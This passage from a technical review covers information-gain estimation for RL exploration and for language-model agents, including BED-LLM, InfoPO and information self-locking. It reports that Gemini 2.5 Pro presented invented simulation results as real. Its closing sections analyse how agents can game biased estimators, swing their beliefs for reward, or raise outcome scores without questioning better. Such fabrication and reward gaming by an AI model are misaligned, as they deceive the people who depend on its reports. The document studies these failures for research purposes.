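| Which of the eight hypotheses is true | 0 | 0 |
| The coin's probability of heads | 0.279 | about 0.0007 |
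| How the coin has just landed | 1 | 1 |

This matters for agents that maintain beliefs about the current state of the world, as many world models do. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair die. The agent's uncertainty about the face falls from ln 6 nats (2.585 bits) to zero when it looks, so each throw gives a real gain of that amount, and a thousand throws give 2,585 bits. The estimator has made no error, and subtracting the noise doesn't help, because the observation contains no noise once the state is known.

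Defining the unknown as a fixed fact limits how much an agent can expect to learn in total. For the eight hypotheses, the limit is the 3 bits it lacks. Caron and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues both reward information about the parameters of the world's dynamics. Furutanpey and Dustdar start from a theory that also rewards information about the state, but they drop that term. An agent rewarded only for information about the parameters has no reason to find out where its keys are today unless a separate task reward makes the search worthwhile.

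An agent can also gain information about fixed facts that are worthless. If it can draw new coins from a bag, each with its own unknown probability of heads, it gains 0.279 bits from the first flip of every coin for as long as the bag lasts. Belikov doubts that an agent's reward alone can prevent such traps and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose control of its movements until it found food. The proposal is part of a research agenda and has no experimental results yet.

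### Subtracting a learned noise level

If prediction error is the EIG plus noise, another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error the world model will still make on a transition after training has finished. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction. With the logarithmic error and a perfect critic, the expected reward under the agent's own beliefs would equal the EIG. But if the critic estimated the coin's noise at 0.4 bits instead of 1, the agent would earn 0.6 bits per flip and would prefer the coin to question B.

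Bhaskara and Wang argue that this mistake corrects itself, because each return to the coin gives the critic another training example. They tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on each visit. The table gives the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

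| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the patterns | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND on the positions | 2.22 |
| Error minus learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing grey for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent using this critic spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random moves and 95.3% when the critic was given the true noise level.

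The grid is an easy place to learn a noise level, because the agent revisits the same cells and every noisy cell is equally noisy. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method in larger environments. The critic learns the error that this particular network cannot remove, including error from patterns too complex for it. The agent will therefore treat such patterns as noise. This saves effort, but it means the reward measures what the network can learn in practice rather than what there is to know.

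### Rewarding learning progress

A related idea is to reward the fall in prediction error as the model trains, since the error on pure noise doesn't fall. The simplest version compares the error on one observation before and after a single training step. That comparison is noisy, and in the table this version did worse than random moves.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reduce this noise by training a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the model would have made. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, sets the reward to the predicted old error minus the current error. They prove that, with Gaussian noise and a suitable measure of error, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the realised information gain. This bound allows the reward to be large when the gain is small, so it does not show on its own that the agent will rank experiments correctly.

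In a test with images of handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimated noise variance took about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two kinds of transition.

Hou and colleagues also tested exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. With a wall of random pixels in the maze, the agent reached 1,434 states on average. When an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph, it reached 1,340. Across these two settings and one without noise, it averaged 1,348 states, 95 more than the next-best method.

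One experiment compared methods in a version of Mountain Car, with and without an action that produces random observations. The numbers are the percentage of the state space each method covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
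| Prediction error minus estimated variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Without noise, four of the six rival methods covered more than Learning Progress Monitoring did. A method that measures how far new states are from old ones also narrowly beat it in the noise-free maze. A designer who knows that the environment has no noise source may therefore do better with ensemble disagreement. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the ensemble is within the spread of its own runs (standard deviation 14.6 points). On Atari video games, it had the highest score in four of six settings, and its scores changed by less than 5% when Hou and colleagues added the noisy action. Learning progress can also be small because learning is slow, for example when a model needs thousands of examples before its error begins to fall.

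### Counting each discovery once

Ensembles resist noise better than prediction error does, but a bonus computed separately for each step can count the same information twice. An agent that plans to ask question A twice would credit itself with 2 bits, although the second answer adds nothing. For question B it would count 1.062 bits instead of the correct 0.742. Joseph and colleagues correct this in agents that plan with imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Their reward, conditional information gain, is based on the rule that the information from a whole sequence is the sum of what each step adds to the stored data and the earlier steps:

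$$I(\theta;s_{1:T}\mid\mathcal{D})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;s_t\mid s_{<t},\mathcal{D})$$

Here s₁ to s_T are the imagined states and 𝒟 is the stored data. The program approximates each term by measuring how much the ensemble disagrees at step t and subtracting the part that earlier steps already account for. It then adds a constant for the noise and takes the logarithm.

The ceiling of log M is a serious problem here because one imagined observation can identify the ensemble member, and after that, later steps earn no reward. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by reducing the disagreement between each pair of steps to a single number, the sum over all dimensions of the state. The reward can then reflect more separate discoveries than there are ensemble members, but the total is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the information gain. Without this change, exploration stopped early in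 training on a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot.

They compared seven methods on twelve tasks, five of which included a distractor that responded to actions with random observations. On the three grid-world tasks with the distractor, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore, which rewards ensemble disagreement separately at each step, kept succeeding. The other five methods, which were RND, prediction error on learned features and three that reward varied or newly visited states, fell to almost no successes. Conditional information gain did better than Plan2Explore on all three tasks, and because both use the same ensemble, the difference comes from the reward.

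It also had the best overall score across the twelve tasks, but it was not the best on every one. In a grid maze without noise, a method that seeks varied states completed about twice as many episodes as it did. On a button puzzle with the distractor, a method that multiplies novelty within an episode by ensemble disagreement did best, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why. On an easy manipulation task, Plan2Explore and RND covered everything sooner.

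The method assumes one noise level for the whole environment, so it may overstate the noise in quiet regions and understate it in noisy ones. The experiments used five ensemble members and did not test the method on real episodes of hundreds of steps. Computation grows with the cube of the episode length, and the errors of a small ensemble would accumulate over that many steps.

### Penalising noise

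Furutanpey and Dustdar go further than removing noise from the reward and make the agent avoid it. Their target is the information gain minus a weight λ times the noise:

$$U = I(\theta;s'\mid s,a,\mathcal{D})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)]\big]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The agent explores while there is information to gain, then prefers predictable outcomes. Such an agent would leave the television even if a poor estimate still gave it a small reward for watching.

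The penalty can also make the agent reject useful experiments. Question B has an EIG of 0.531 bits and question F, whether hypothesis 1 is true, has 0.483. But B has 0.469 bits of noise and F only 0.081, so with any λ above about 0.12 the agent prefers F, the less informative question. To reduce this problem, the working version cancels the penalty when the next few steps lead somewhere the agent has rarely been. It also uses visit counts instead of a measured information gain, so it rewards unfamiliar actions even when there is nothing to learn from them. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on two 10-by-10 grids, one with randomly moving butterflies to catch and one with a maze, and left detailed comparisons with other methods for later work.

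## Estimates built on a language model's own beliefs

When nobody has written down the hypotheses and likelihoods that an EIG depends on, a program can get them from a language model. For example, the model can list what a user might want and predict how someone who wanted each thing would probably answer a given question. Even if the program's arithmetic is correct, the estimate can be wrong because the model's probabilities are wrong or contradict one another. Developers use such estimates to choose an agent's next question, and related measures of information gain as a reward for training agents.

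### Choosing a question with BED-LLM

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) built a program that plays Twenty Questions by maximising EIG over a language model's beliefs. Each turn has five steps.

1. The program prompts the model for a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the answers so far, and adds them to those from the previous turn.
2. It asks the model how probable each earlier answer would be if a hypothesis were true. It discards the hypothesis if any of these probabilities falls below a cut-off, and gives all the survivors equal weight.
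3. It shows the model the surviving hypotheses and asks for questions that split them into roughly equal groups.
4. For every pair of hypothesis and question, it reads the probability of each possible answer from the model's output probabilities where it can.
5. It computes the EIG of every question, asks the question with the highest value, and records the answer.

With N surviving hypotheses, the estimate for a question ξ is

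$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(\xi)=H\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid\theta_n,\xi)\right]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\left[p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid\theta_n,\xi)\right]$$

This is the formula for an ensemble's disagreement, with hypotheses in place of networks. It is exact for the listed hypotheses and the model's answer probabilities. Any error comes from missing hypotheses, weighting the listed ones equally, or wrong answer probabilities.

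Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the second term with made-up numbers for a game about celebrities. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain once the person's identity is known, so its EIG is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, of which 0.88 would remain, so its EIG is 0.01 bits. Earlier methods for language models assumed that the hypothesis determines the answer, so they dropped the second term and would have scored these two questions almost equally.

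The filter in step 2 replaces Bayes' rule. It suits games in which the answers are nearly certain, but it can give wrong estimates when answers are noisy. Suppose the program receives a "yes" to question B, whose source is wrong 10% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, asking B again is then worth 0.211 bits. A filter with a cut-off of 0.2 would delete the last four hypotheses and value a second B at 0 bits. A filter with a cut-off of 0.05 would keep all eight with equal weight and value a second B at 0.531 bits, the same as the first. The higher cut-off also deletes the true hypothesis whenever the source gives a wrong answer, and deletes it again each time the model proposes it.

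### Which parts of BED-LLM matter

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second model answered the questions. Across all their set-ups, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model for its next question. The table averages over the 18 main combinations of model and category.

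| How the program chose questions | Success after 20 questions (%) |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 70.7 |
| Maximise the entropy of the answer, ignoring noise | 57.6 |
| Split the hypotheses evenly, assuming certain answers | 55.4 |
| Estimate EIG from entropies over hypotheses instead of answers | 42.2 |
| Ask the model to reason before each question | 39.5 |
| Show the model the candidate questions and ask for the most informative | 38.6 |
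| Ask the model directly for a question | 30.3 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 26.8 |

The filter made the largest difference. Without it, calculating EIG gave worse results than not calculating it, because the models kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male.

The gap between 70.7% and 42.2% comes from the order in which a program samples from the language model. Sampling a hypothesis and then asking for the answer gives a different joint distribution from sampling an answer and then asking for the hypothesis. BED-LLM samples hypotheses first, so it only needs entropies over a few possible answers. Sampling answers first requires an entropy over every hypothesis the model might name, and the model's distribution over hypotheses is far too narrow. When Choudhury and colleagues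 asked for a celebrity 200 times after two questions, most replies named one of a handful of very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh.

Both terms of the formula also have to come from the same probabilities. Choudhury and colleagues advise against using the entropy of the model's direct prediction, made without mentioning any hypothesis, as the first term, because the result is no longer a true EIG. Suppose every hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so the answer carries no information, but the model's direct prediction is 0.5. The estimate is then 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as for question B. If the direct prediction for question B is instead 0.9, the estimate for B is zero. Unlike the learned-marginal bound, this estimate can be either too high or too low.

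In a harder test, the unknown was a paragraph describing a person's taste in films. The program asked five questions, and after each one the model recommended ten films for a simulated user to rate. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, but by a smaller margin than in Twenty Questions. Maximising the entropy of the answer gave no improvement over direct prompting. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when a model from a different family played the user, which is encouraging, since real people will not answer as the questioning model predicts.

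### Comparing a model's beliefs with Bayes' rule

BED-LLM never asks the language model to combine evidence. Filbry and colleagues, at Oxford, tested whether newer models can do that themselves.

Filbry and colleagues first tested whether language models give coherent probabilities, using 30 sets of forecasting questions. If someone's probabilities break the basic rules, a bettor can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit, which philosophers call a Dutch book. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets contained a violation. When the questions came in a single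 conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A program that gathers probabilities from separate conversations therefore has to reconcile them itself.

The next test compared the model's updates with an exact Bayesian calculation on the same evidence. It used two environments. In Twenty Questions with 40 animals, the true answer probabilities can't be specified, so the calculation used the model's own probability for each answer, and the test measured whether the model's updates were consistent with those probabilities. ProteinWorld gives the model an invented set of eight protein classes and six experiments, along with every probability it needs. Filbry and colleagues also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments, to measure the effect of the model's errors.

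Without reasoning (generating intermediate text before the answer), all five models drifted far from the exact beliefs within a few experiments. By the end, in both environments, the probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent's. In one case with four proteins and a single measurement, Gemma 4 31B gave the two remaining candidates probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, while the exact values were 0.967 and 0.033. The model's beliefs had an entropy of 0.94 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for the exact beliefs. An agent with the model's beliefs would therefore expect up to 0.94 bits from an experiment that separates the two candidates, although the exact EIG of any experiment is at most 0.21 bits.

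With reasoning on, the same model gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. In ProteinWorld, the reasoning models' updates stayed close to exact however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In Twenty Questions, its updates remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end. The models also wrote thousands of words rechecking results that were already right, and this extra text accumulates when an agent updates after every experiment.

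A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihood, because each protein's hidden attributes depend on one another in complicated ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and correctly identified that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but reported made-up results as though it had. The table shows one such case after two experiments. All four proteins started with equal probability, so the entropy began at 2 bits.

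| | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 0.06 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

The two experiments provided almost no information, but the invented simulation gave an apparent gain of 1.21 bits, about twenty times the real gain. Telling the model not to simulate stopped it from inventing results, but its rough approximations then gave two proteins zero probability, which no later evidence can raise. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and across the full set of runs it matched the Bayesian agent. Not every model invents results. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code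 and approximated from the start.

Filbry and colleagues then rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt on three open reasoning models. The prompt told the model to use its own reasoning to list up to ten animals and ten questions, work out each question's EIG and choose the best one to ask. The prompted models matched BED-LLM and at some stages beat it. Filbry and colleagues conclude that tightly controlled programs like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary, but they still want an explicit record of the agent's beliefs so that people can inspect it and separate conversations stay consistent. The comparison measured how often the models guessed the animal, so it does not show that the EIG values in their reasoning were accurate.

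### Choosing biology experiments

Prompting did much less well when the evidence was harder to weigh. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models real biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug suppresses a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and results from related experiments. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but the probabilities they stated scored no better than answering 50% every time. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to state probabilities that score well as forecasts, and named the trained model Ibis0.

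In the experiment-selection test, the agent sees a hypothesis and 16 experiments whose results are hidden, and reveals one at a time. To estimate an experiment's EIG, the program first gets the probability p₊ that the experiment will support the specific claim it tests. A second trained model writes one imaginary result that supports the claim, y⁺, and one that does not, y⁻. Ibis0 then gives its belief in the main hypothesis θ after each:

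$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)\approx H[p(\theta)]-p_+\,H[p(\theta\mid y^+)]-(1-p_+)\,H[p(\theta\mid y^-)]$$

| How the agent chose its first experiment | Drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| EIG with simulated results | 0.155 |
| EIG with results drawn from the training data | 0.131 |
| Best language model asked to choose | 0.062 |
| Random choice | 0.023 |

The EIG-based choice extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, averaged over three areas of biology, although the two were level in the drug data. Ibis0 did no better than other prompted models when Igoe and colleagues asked it to choose, so better probabilities helped only when a program used them to compute the EIG.

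The factor of 2.5 probably overstates the practical advantage. It covers only the first experiment, and the drop in entropy is that of a version of Ibis0 whose updates were about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified. Judged by the probability given to the truth, a more direct measure, the EIG-based agent needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

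The estimate also assumes that the revised beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the results, average to the current belief. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but a language model may not satisfy it. If the model would move from 0.5 to 0.9 after either result, the formula gives 0.531 bits. A Bayesian who expected to end at 0.9 after either result would already be at 0.9 and would gain nothing from the experiment.

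### Rewarding evidence for the right answer

Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. Trainers commonly sample a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is reinforced, even if some asked excellent questions. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all attempts scored the same in 31–42% of groups early in training on two benchmarks, and in 76–81% on a third with longer tasks. Rewarding information gain lets the model learn from such groups.

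InfoReasoner, a method for training models that search for documents, estimates beliefs from the model's own answers. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, sample 12 answers to a question without retrieved evidence and 12 with it. A separate model groups answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", and the total probability of a group measures belief in that answer. The natural reward for a search is the resulting drop in entropy:

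$$r_t^{\text{ent}}=H[p(c\mid B)]-H[p(c\mid C_t)]$$

Here c is a group of equivalent answers, B is the question without evidence, and C_t is the question with the evidence from search t. As Hu and colleagues point out, this reward is still positive when the model becomes confidently wrong. They therefore reward the increase in the log-probability of c*, the group that contains the known correct answer, and add it to the score for the final answer:

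$$r_t=\log p(c^*\mid C_t)-\log p(c^*\mid B),\qquad R=\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

T is the number of searches and λ is a weight. In the earlier case where the source behind question B secretly flips a coin, the reward based on the drop in entropy is 0.531 bits for every first answer, right or wrong. The reward based on the correct answer averages −0.737 bits, so an agent trained on that reward would learn to avoid the source.

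A 3-billion-parameter model answered 29.9% of questions correctly on average over seven benchmarks with λ = 0 and 34.6% with λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, it scored 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%, so every positive value tested improved accuracy. The scores vary irregularly with λ, and part of the advantage at 0.6 may be chance.

If the model's probabilities were coherent and matched how often each answer was correct, the average of r_t would equal the EIG. Otherwise, using the known answer corrects for the error, but it also limits the method to training questions that already have answers. According to Kong and colleagues, IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization), another method for search agents, also measures gain by how much belief in the answer improves.

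### Rewarding feedback that changes the next action

InfoPO needs no known answer for its information reward. It trains agents that must question a user whose request is vague, such as "book me a flight next week", and it rewards a turn if the user's reply changes what the agent does next. Write h_t for the conversation so far, o_t for the reply, and y₁ to y_L for the words of the agent's next action. The reward is

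$$r_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,o_t,y_{<k})-\log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big]$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to each word, and ∅ is a placeholder, the text "No information found.", that replaces the reply. The computation reuses the words the agent actually produced, so it requires no further conversation.

Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. But their proof compares the agent's behaviour after the real reply with its average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given. The reward they compute uses the placeholder instead. The effect of the substitution follows from a short derivation that is not part of their proof. Let m(a | h) be the probability of action a averaged over possible replies, and let π_∅(a | h) be its probability after the placeholder.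 Leaving aside the division by L, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h,o)}{\pi_\varnothing(a\mid h)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h,o)}{m(a\mid h)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{m(a\mid h)}{\pi_\varnothing(a\mid h)}\right]=I(o;a\mid h)+\mathrm{KL}\big(m\,\|\,\pi_\varnothing\big)$$

I is the mutual information. The average can be higher than I but never lower, as with the learned-marginal bound. Here the placeholder takes the place of the learned marginal.

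For example, suppose that after any actual reply, even an empty one, the agent goes ahead with the booking 90% of the time and otherwise asks again. After "No information found." it goes ahead only 10% of the time. The mutual information is zero because the content of the reply makes no difference, but the agent is still rewarded with the divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits.

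InfoPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so an excess distorts training only if it is larger for some turns than for others. Kong and colleagues found the method robust to different placeholders, but this does not rule out an excess, since several placeholders could inflate the rewards for the same turns. Replacing the placeholder with an average over simulated replies would shrink the excess as the number of replies grew, but it would require many more passes through the model.

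Even the exact mutual information measures how far replies change the agent's actions, which may have little to do with what the user wants. An agent that switches back and forth between plans for no good reason can earn the reward each time. Kong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the information an agent needs to succeed. If a user has one of M equally likely intentions, an agent that identifies the right one with probability 1 − δ must accumulate at least log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1), where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For eight intentions and a 10% error rate, this is 2.25 bits. An agent can collect that much information and still fail to identify the right intention.

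InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the task score, using a gate to set the weight on information. This weight is largest when every attempt in a group has the same task score, and falls towards zero as the scores spread out. The table gives average scores over all the benchmark tasks for two small models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
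| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Both rewards, fixed weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Both rewards, with the gate | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on the information reward alone than with no training, so the information reward needs to be combined with the task score to be useful.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the reward encourages vague open questions that draw long, irrelevant replies. They compared such questions with targeted ones about specific details the task requires. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic open ones, though these shares depend partly on how often the agent asked each kind. The reward correlated only weakly with response length (0.157), and targeted questions still earned higher rewards among responses of similar length. Without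 the gate, the agent asked generic open questions much more often, and both the conversations and the responses grew longer.

On the benchmark with the longest tasks, they labelled the agent's actions and measured how strongly the replies affected what it did next. The average effect was 0.380 after a good action and 0.017 after a meaningless one. So the reward favours useful turns on average, but these averages do not identify the individual turns where the placeholder inflates it.

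### When reward rises and information gathering does not

Rewarding only the final result has its own problem, which *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls information self-locking. The researchers trained agents on two tasks, rewarding the outcome but not the information gathered. In one, the agent infers a user's hidden preferences by asking them to compare items. In the other, it questions a simulated patient to reach a diagnosis. For each turn, the researchers recorded how informative the question was (in the medical task, how many new clinical facts it brought out) and whether the agent's beliefs moved towards the truth. During training, the reward rose while the informativeness of the questions levelled off or fell, and belief updating improved only a little.

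Zou and colleagues tested what the medical agents were relying on by replacing every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after training. The trained agent scored higher overall but depended about half as much on what the patient said. A measure of how closely it kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Training had largely made the agent better at guessing from the opening description, but someone who watched only the reward would conclude that it had become better at questioning patients.

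Zou and colleagues explain this by two weaknesses that sustain each other. If the agent updates its beliefs badly, a good question does not lead to a better answer, so training does not reinforce asking it. Poor questions in turn give the agent little evidence for learning to update. They tested the first half by keeping the questions fixed and letting a hand-written rule or a stronger model do the updating. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward.

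InfoPO's reward might not correct self-locking, because it rewards a question only if the reply changes the agent's next action, and a self-locked agent makes little use of replies. Zou and colleagues instead use signals from outside the agent's beliefs, such as whether the user revealed anything new. Their method leaves the outcome reward unchanged and shifts credit within each attempt from turns that fail the check to turns that pass it. Across nine tasks, it improved final performance by up to 60 points. However, a check for new information can also credit a question that brings out facts irrelevant to the task.

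## When an error in the estimate becomes an incentive

An agent that always picks the highest estimate favours any error that raises an estimate. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Effect on an agent that picks the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| The same bias for every design | The ranking stays correct |
| Random noise | The winner looks better than it is |
| A bias that depends on the design | The agent favours designs with a large upward bias |
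| An error that depends on the agent's own beliefs | The agent can raise its score by changing its beliefs |

### Equal bias and random noise

A bias that is the same for every design still matters if the agent decides how many questions to ask. If each estimate is 0.05 bits too high, an agent rewarded with the estimate receives an extra 50 bits for asking 1,000 questions, regardless of how much it learns from the answers.

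Random noise averages out over repeated estimates of one design, but not when the agent picks the design with the highest estimate out of many. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true expected information gain of zero, and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The average estimate is about zero, but the highest is about 0.32 bits. With a million designs, the highest is about 0.49 bits. If one of the 1,000 designs has a true expected information gain of 0.25 bits, the agent picks it only about a quarter of the time and otherwise picks one that provides no information.

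Uneven noise makes this worse. If 100 of the 1,000 worthless designs have noise of 0.3 bits instead of 0.1, the winner is almost always one of those 100. Its estimated gain is about 0.75 bits, although a second, independent estimate would average zero. The agent therefore favours the designs it can estimate least well. When its reward is the winning estimate, it can also increase that reward by looking at more candidates.

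### Why lower bounds are safer

Suppose now that the bias depends on the design, and write b(ξ) for the estimate minus the true EIG. Call the best design ξ* and the one the agent picks ξ̂. The agent picked ξ̂ because its estimate was at least as high, so EIG(ξ̂) + b(ξ̂) ≥ EIG(ξ*) + b(ξ*). Rearranging gives a limit on the information the agent loses:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi^*)-\mathrm{EIG}(\hat\xi)\;\le\; b(\hat\xi)-b(\xi^*)$$

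For a lower bound, b is never positive, so the loss is at most the gap between the bound and the true value at the best design. The agent also learns at least as much as the bound, so a more thorough search can only raise that guaranteed minimum.

For an upper bound, the error b is never negative, and the loss can be as large as b at the design the agent picked. The agent picked that design partly because b was large there, so a more thorough search tends to find designs with larger errors.

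In the running example without question A, the learned posterior gives too low an estimate for question B, 0.478 bits, so the agent asks question F instead and loses 0.048 bits. The learned marginal gives an estimate of 0.737 bits for the coin, so the agent flips it and loses all 0.531 bits that question B would have provided. If the agent can search through many coins and finds one to which the learned marginal assigns a 99% chance of heads, the estimate for that coin is 2.33 bits, although a yes-or-no result can provide at most one bit.

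A lower bound can therefore make an agent miss a good experiment, but it does not reward the agent for seeking out errors. This protection depends on three conditions, and a learning agent can break each of them.

First, the samples must be fresh. A lower bound holds on average for a design chosen in advance, but if the program estimates the bound for 1,000 worthless designs and reports the highest estimate, noise of 0.1 bits makes the best one look worth 0.32 bits. Training and scoring on the same samples can do more damage. If an experiment returns a random decimal number unrelated to the eight hypotheses, a network that memorises which hypothesis went with which number scores 3 bits on its training pairs and far below zero on new ones.

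Second, the program must score the learned posterior against the hypothesis that actually produced the result. This hypothesis is known in a simulation but not in the real world, where a tempting shortcut is to average over the agent's own posterior instead. Suppose an agent treats the coin as a source that is right 90% of the time. Its posterior averages −0.737 bits per flip when scored against the true hypothesis, but +0.531 when scored against itself. Under this shortcut, an agent that trains its own posterior could score 3 bits by becoming certain of one hypothesis after any result.

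Third, the agent must not control the model that defines the EIG. The bound applies to the EIG under that model, even if the model is wrong. If training changes the assumed error rate of the source in question B from 10% to 1%, the EIG rises from 0.531 to 0.919 bits. A valid lower bound can rise too, although the source has not improved.

### A belief that swings back and forth

An agent can also earn a reward for changing its beliefs without learning anything. Suppose its probability for a yes-or-no claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, falls back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The table gives the two measures of realised information gain for one cycle, in bits.

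| Change in belief | Divergence | Drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| Whole cycle | 1.268 | 0 |

An agent whose reward is the divergence has collected 126.8 bits after 100 cycles about a claim with only one bit of uncertainty, even though the arithmetic is correct at every step. The agent could produce such a cycle by reading an argument for the claim, then one against it, and forgetting both. This could happen to a language model whose older messages drop out of its context, or to a network that overwrites what it learned earlier.

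Rewarding drops in entropy avoids the problem because increases in entropy earn negative rewards that cancel the positive ones. As Hu and colleagues note, the rewards along any path of beliefs sum to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. The agent can still earn a reward for becoming confidently wrong, but for the eight hypotheses the total never exceeds 3 bits. If a designer replaces negative rewards with zero, this limit no longer holds, and the swinging belief earns 0.531 bits per cycle.

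Designers who reward the divergence between an agent's old and new beliefs, as *VIME* (2016) does, assume that it equals the drop in entropy on average. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that this holds for a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, but agents with approximate beliefs do not update exactly.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect the loop

An exact Bayesian may change its mind many times, but it cannot expect to do so forever about a fixed unknown. The information it expects from a whole sequence of results is the sum of what it expects from each step, and this sum is the initial entropy minus the entropy it expects to be left with:

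$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;y_t\mid y_{<t})=H[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}\big[H[p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})]\big]\;\le\; H[p(\theta)]$$

KL_t is the divergence at step t. Remaining entropy cannot be negative, so the expected total never exceeds the starting entropy, which is 3 bits for the eight hypotheses and 1 bit for a claim at even odds, however many questions the agent asks. Divergences are never negative, so the chance that their total reaches k times its expected value is at most 1/k. For a Bayesian, 100 full swings about an even-odds claim therefore have a probability below 0.8%. The true figure is far smaller, because with question B each return to even odds has a probability of 0.18, and even ten in a row have a probability of about one in 28 million.

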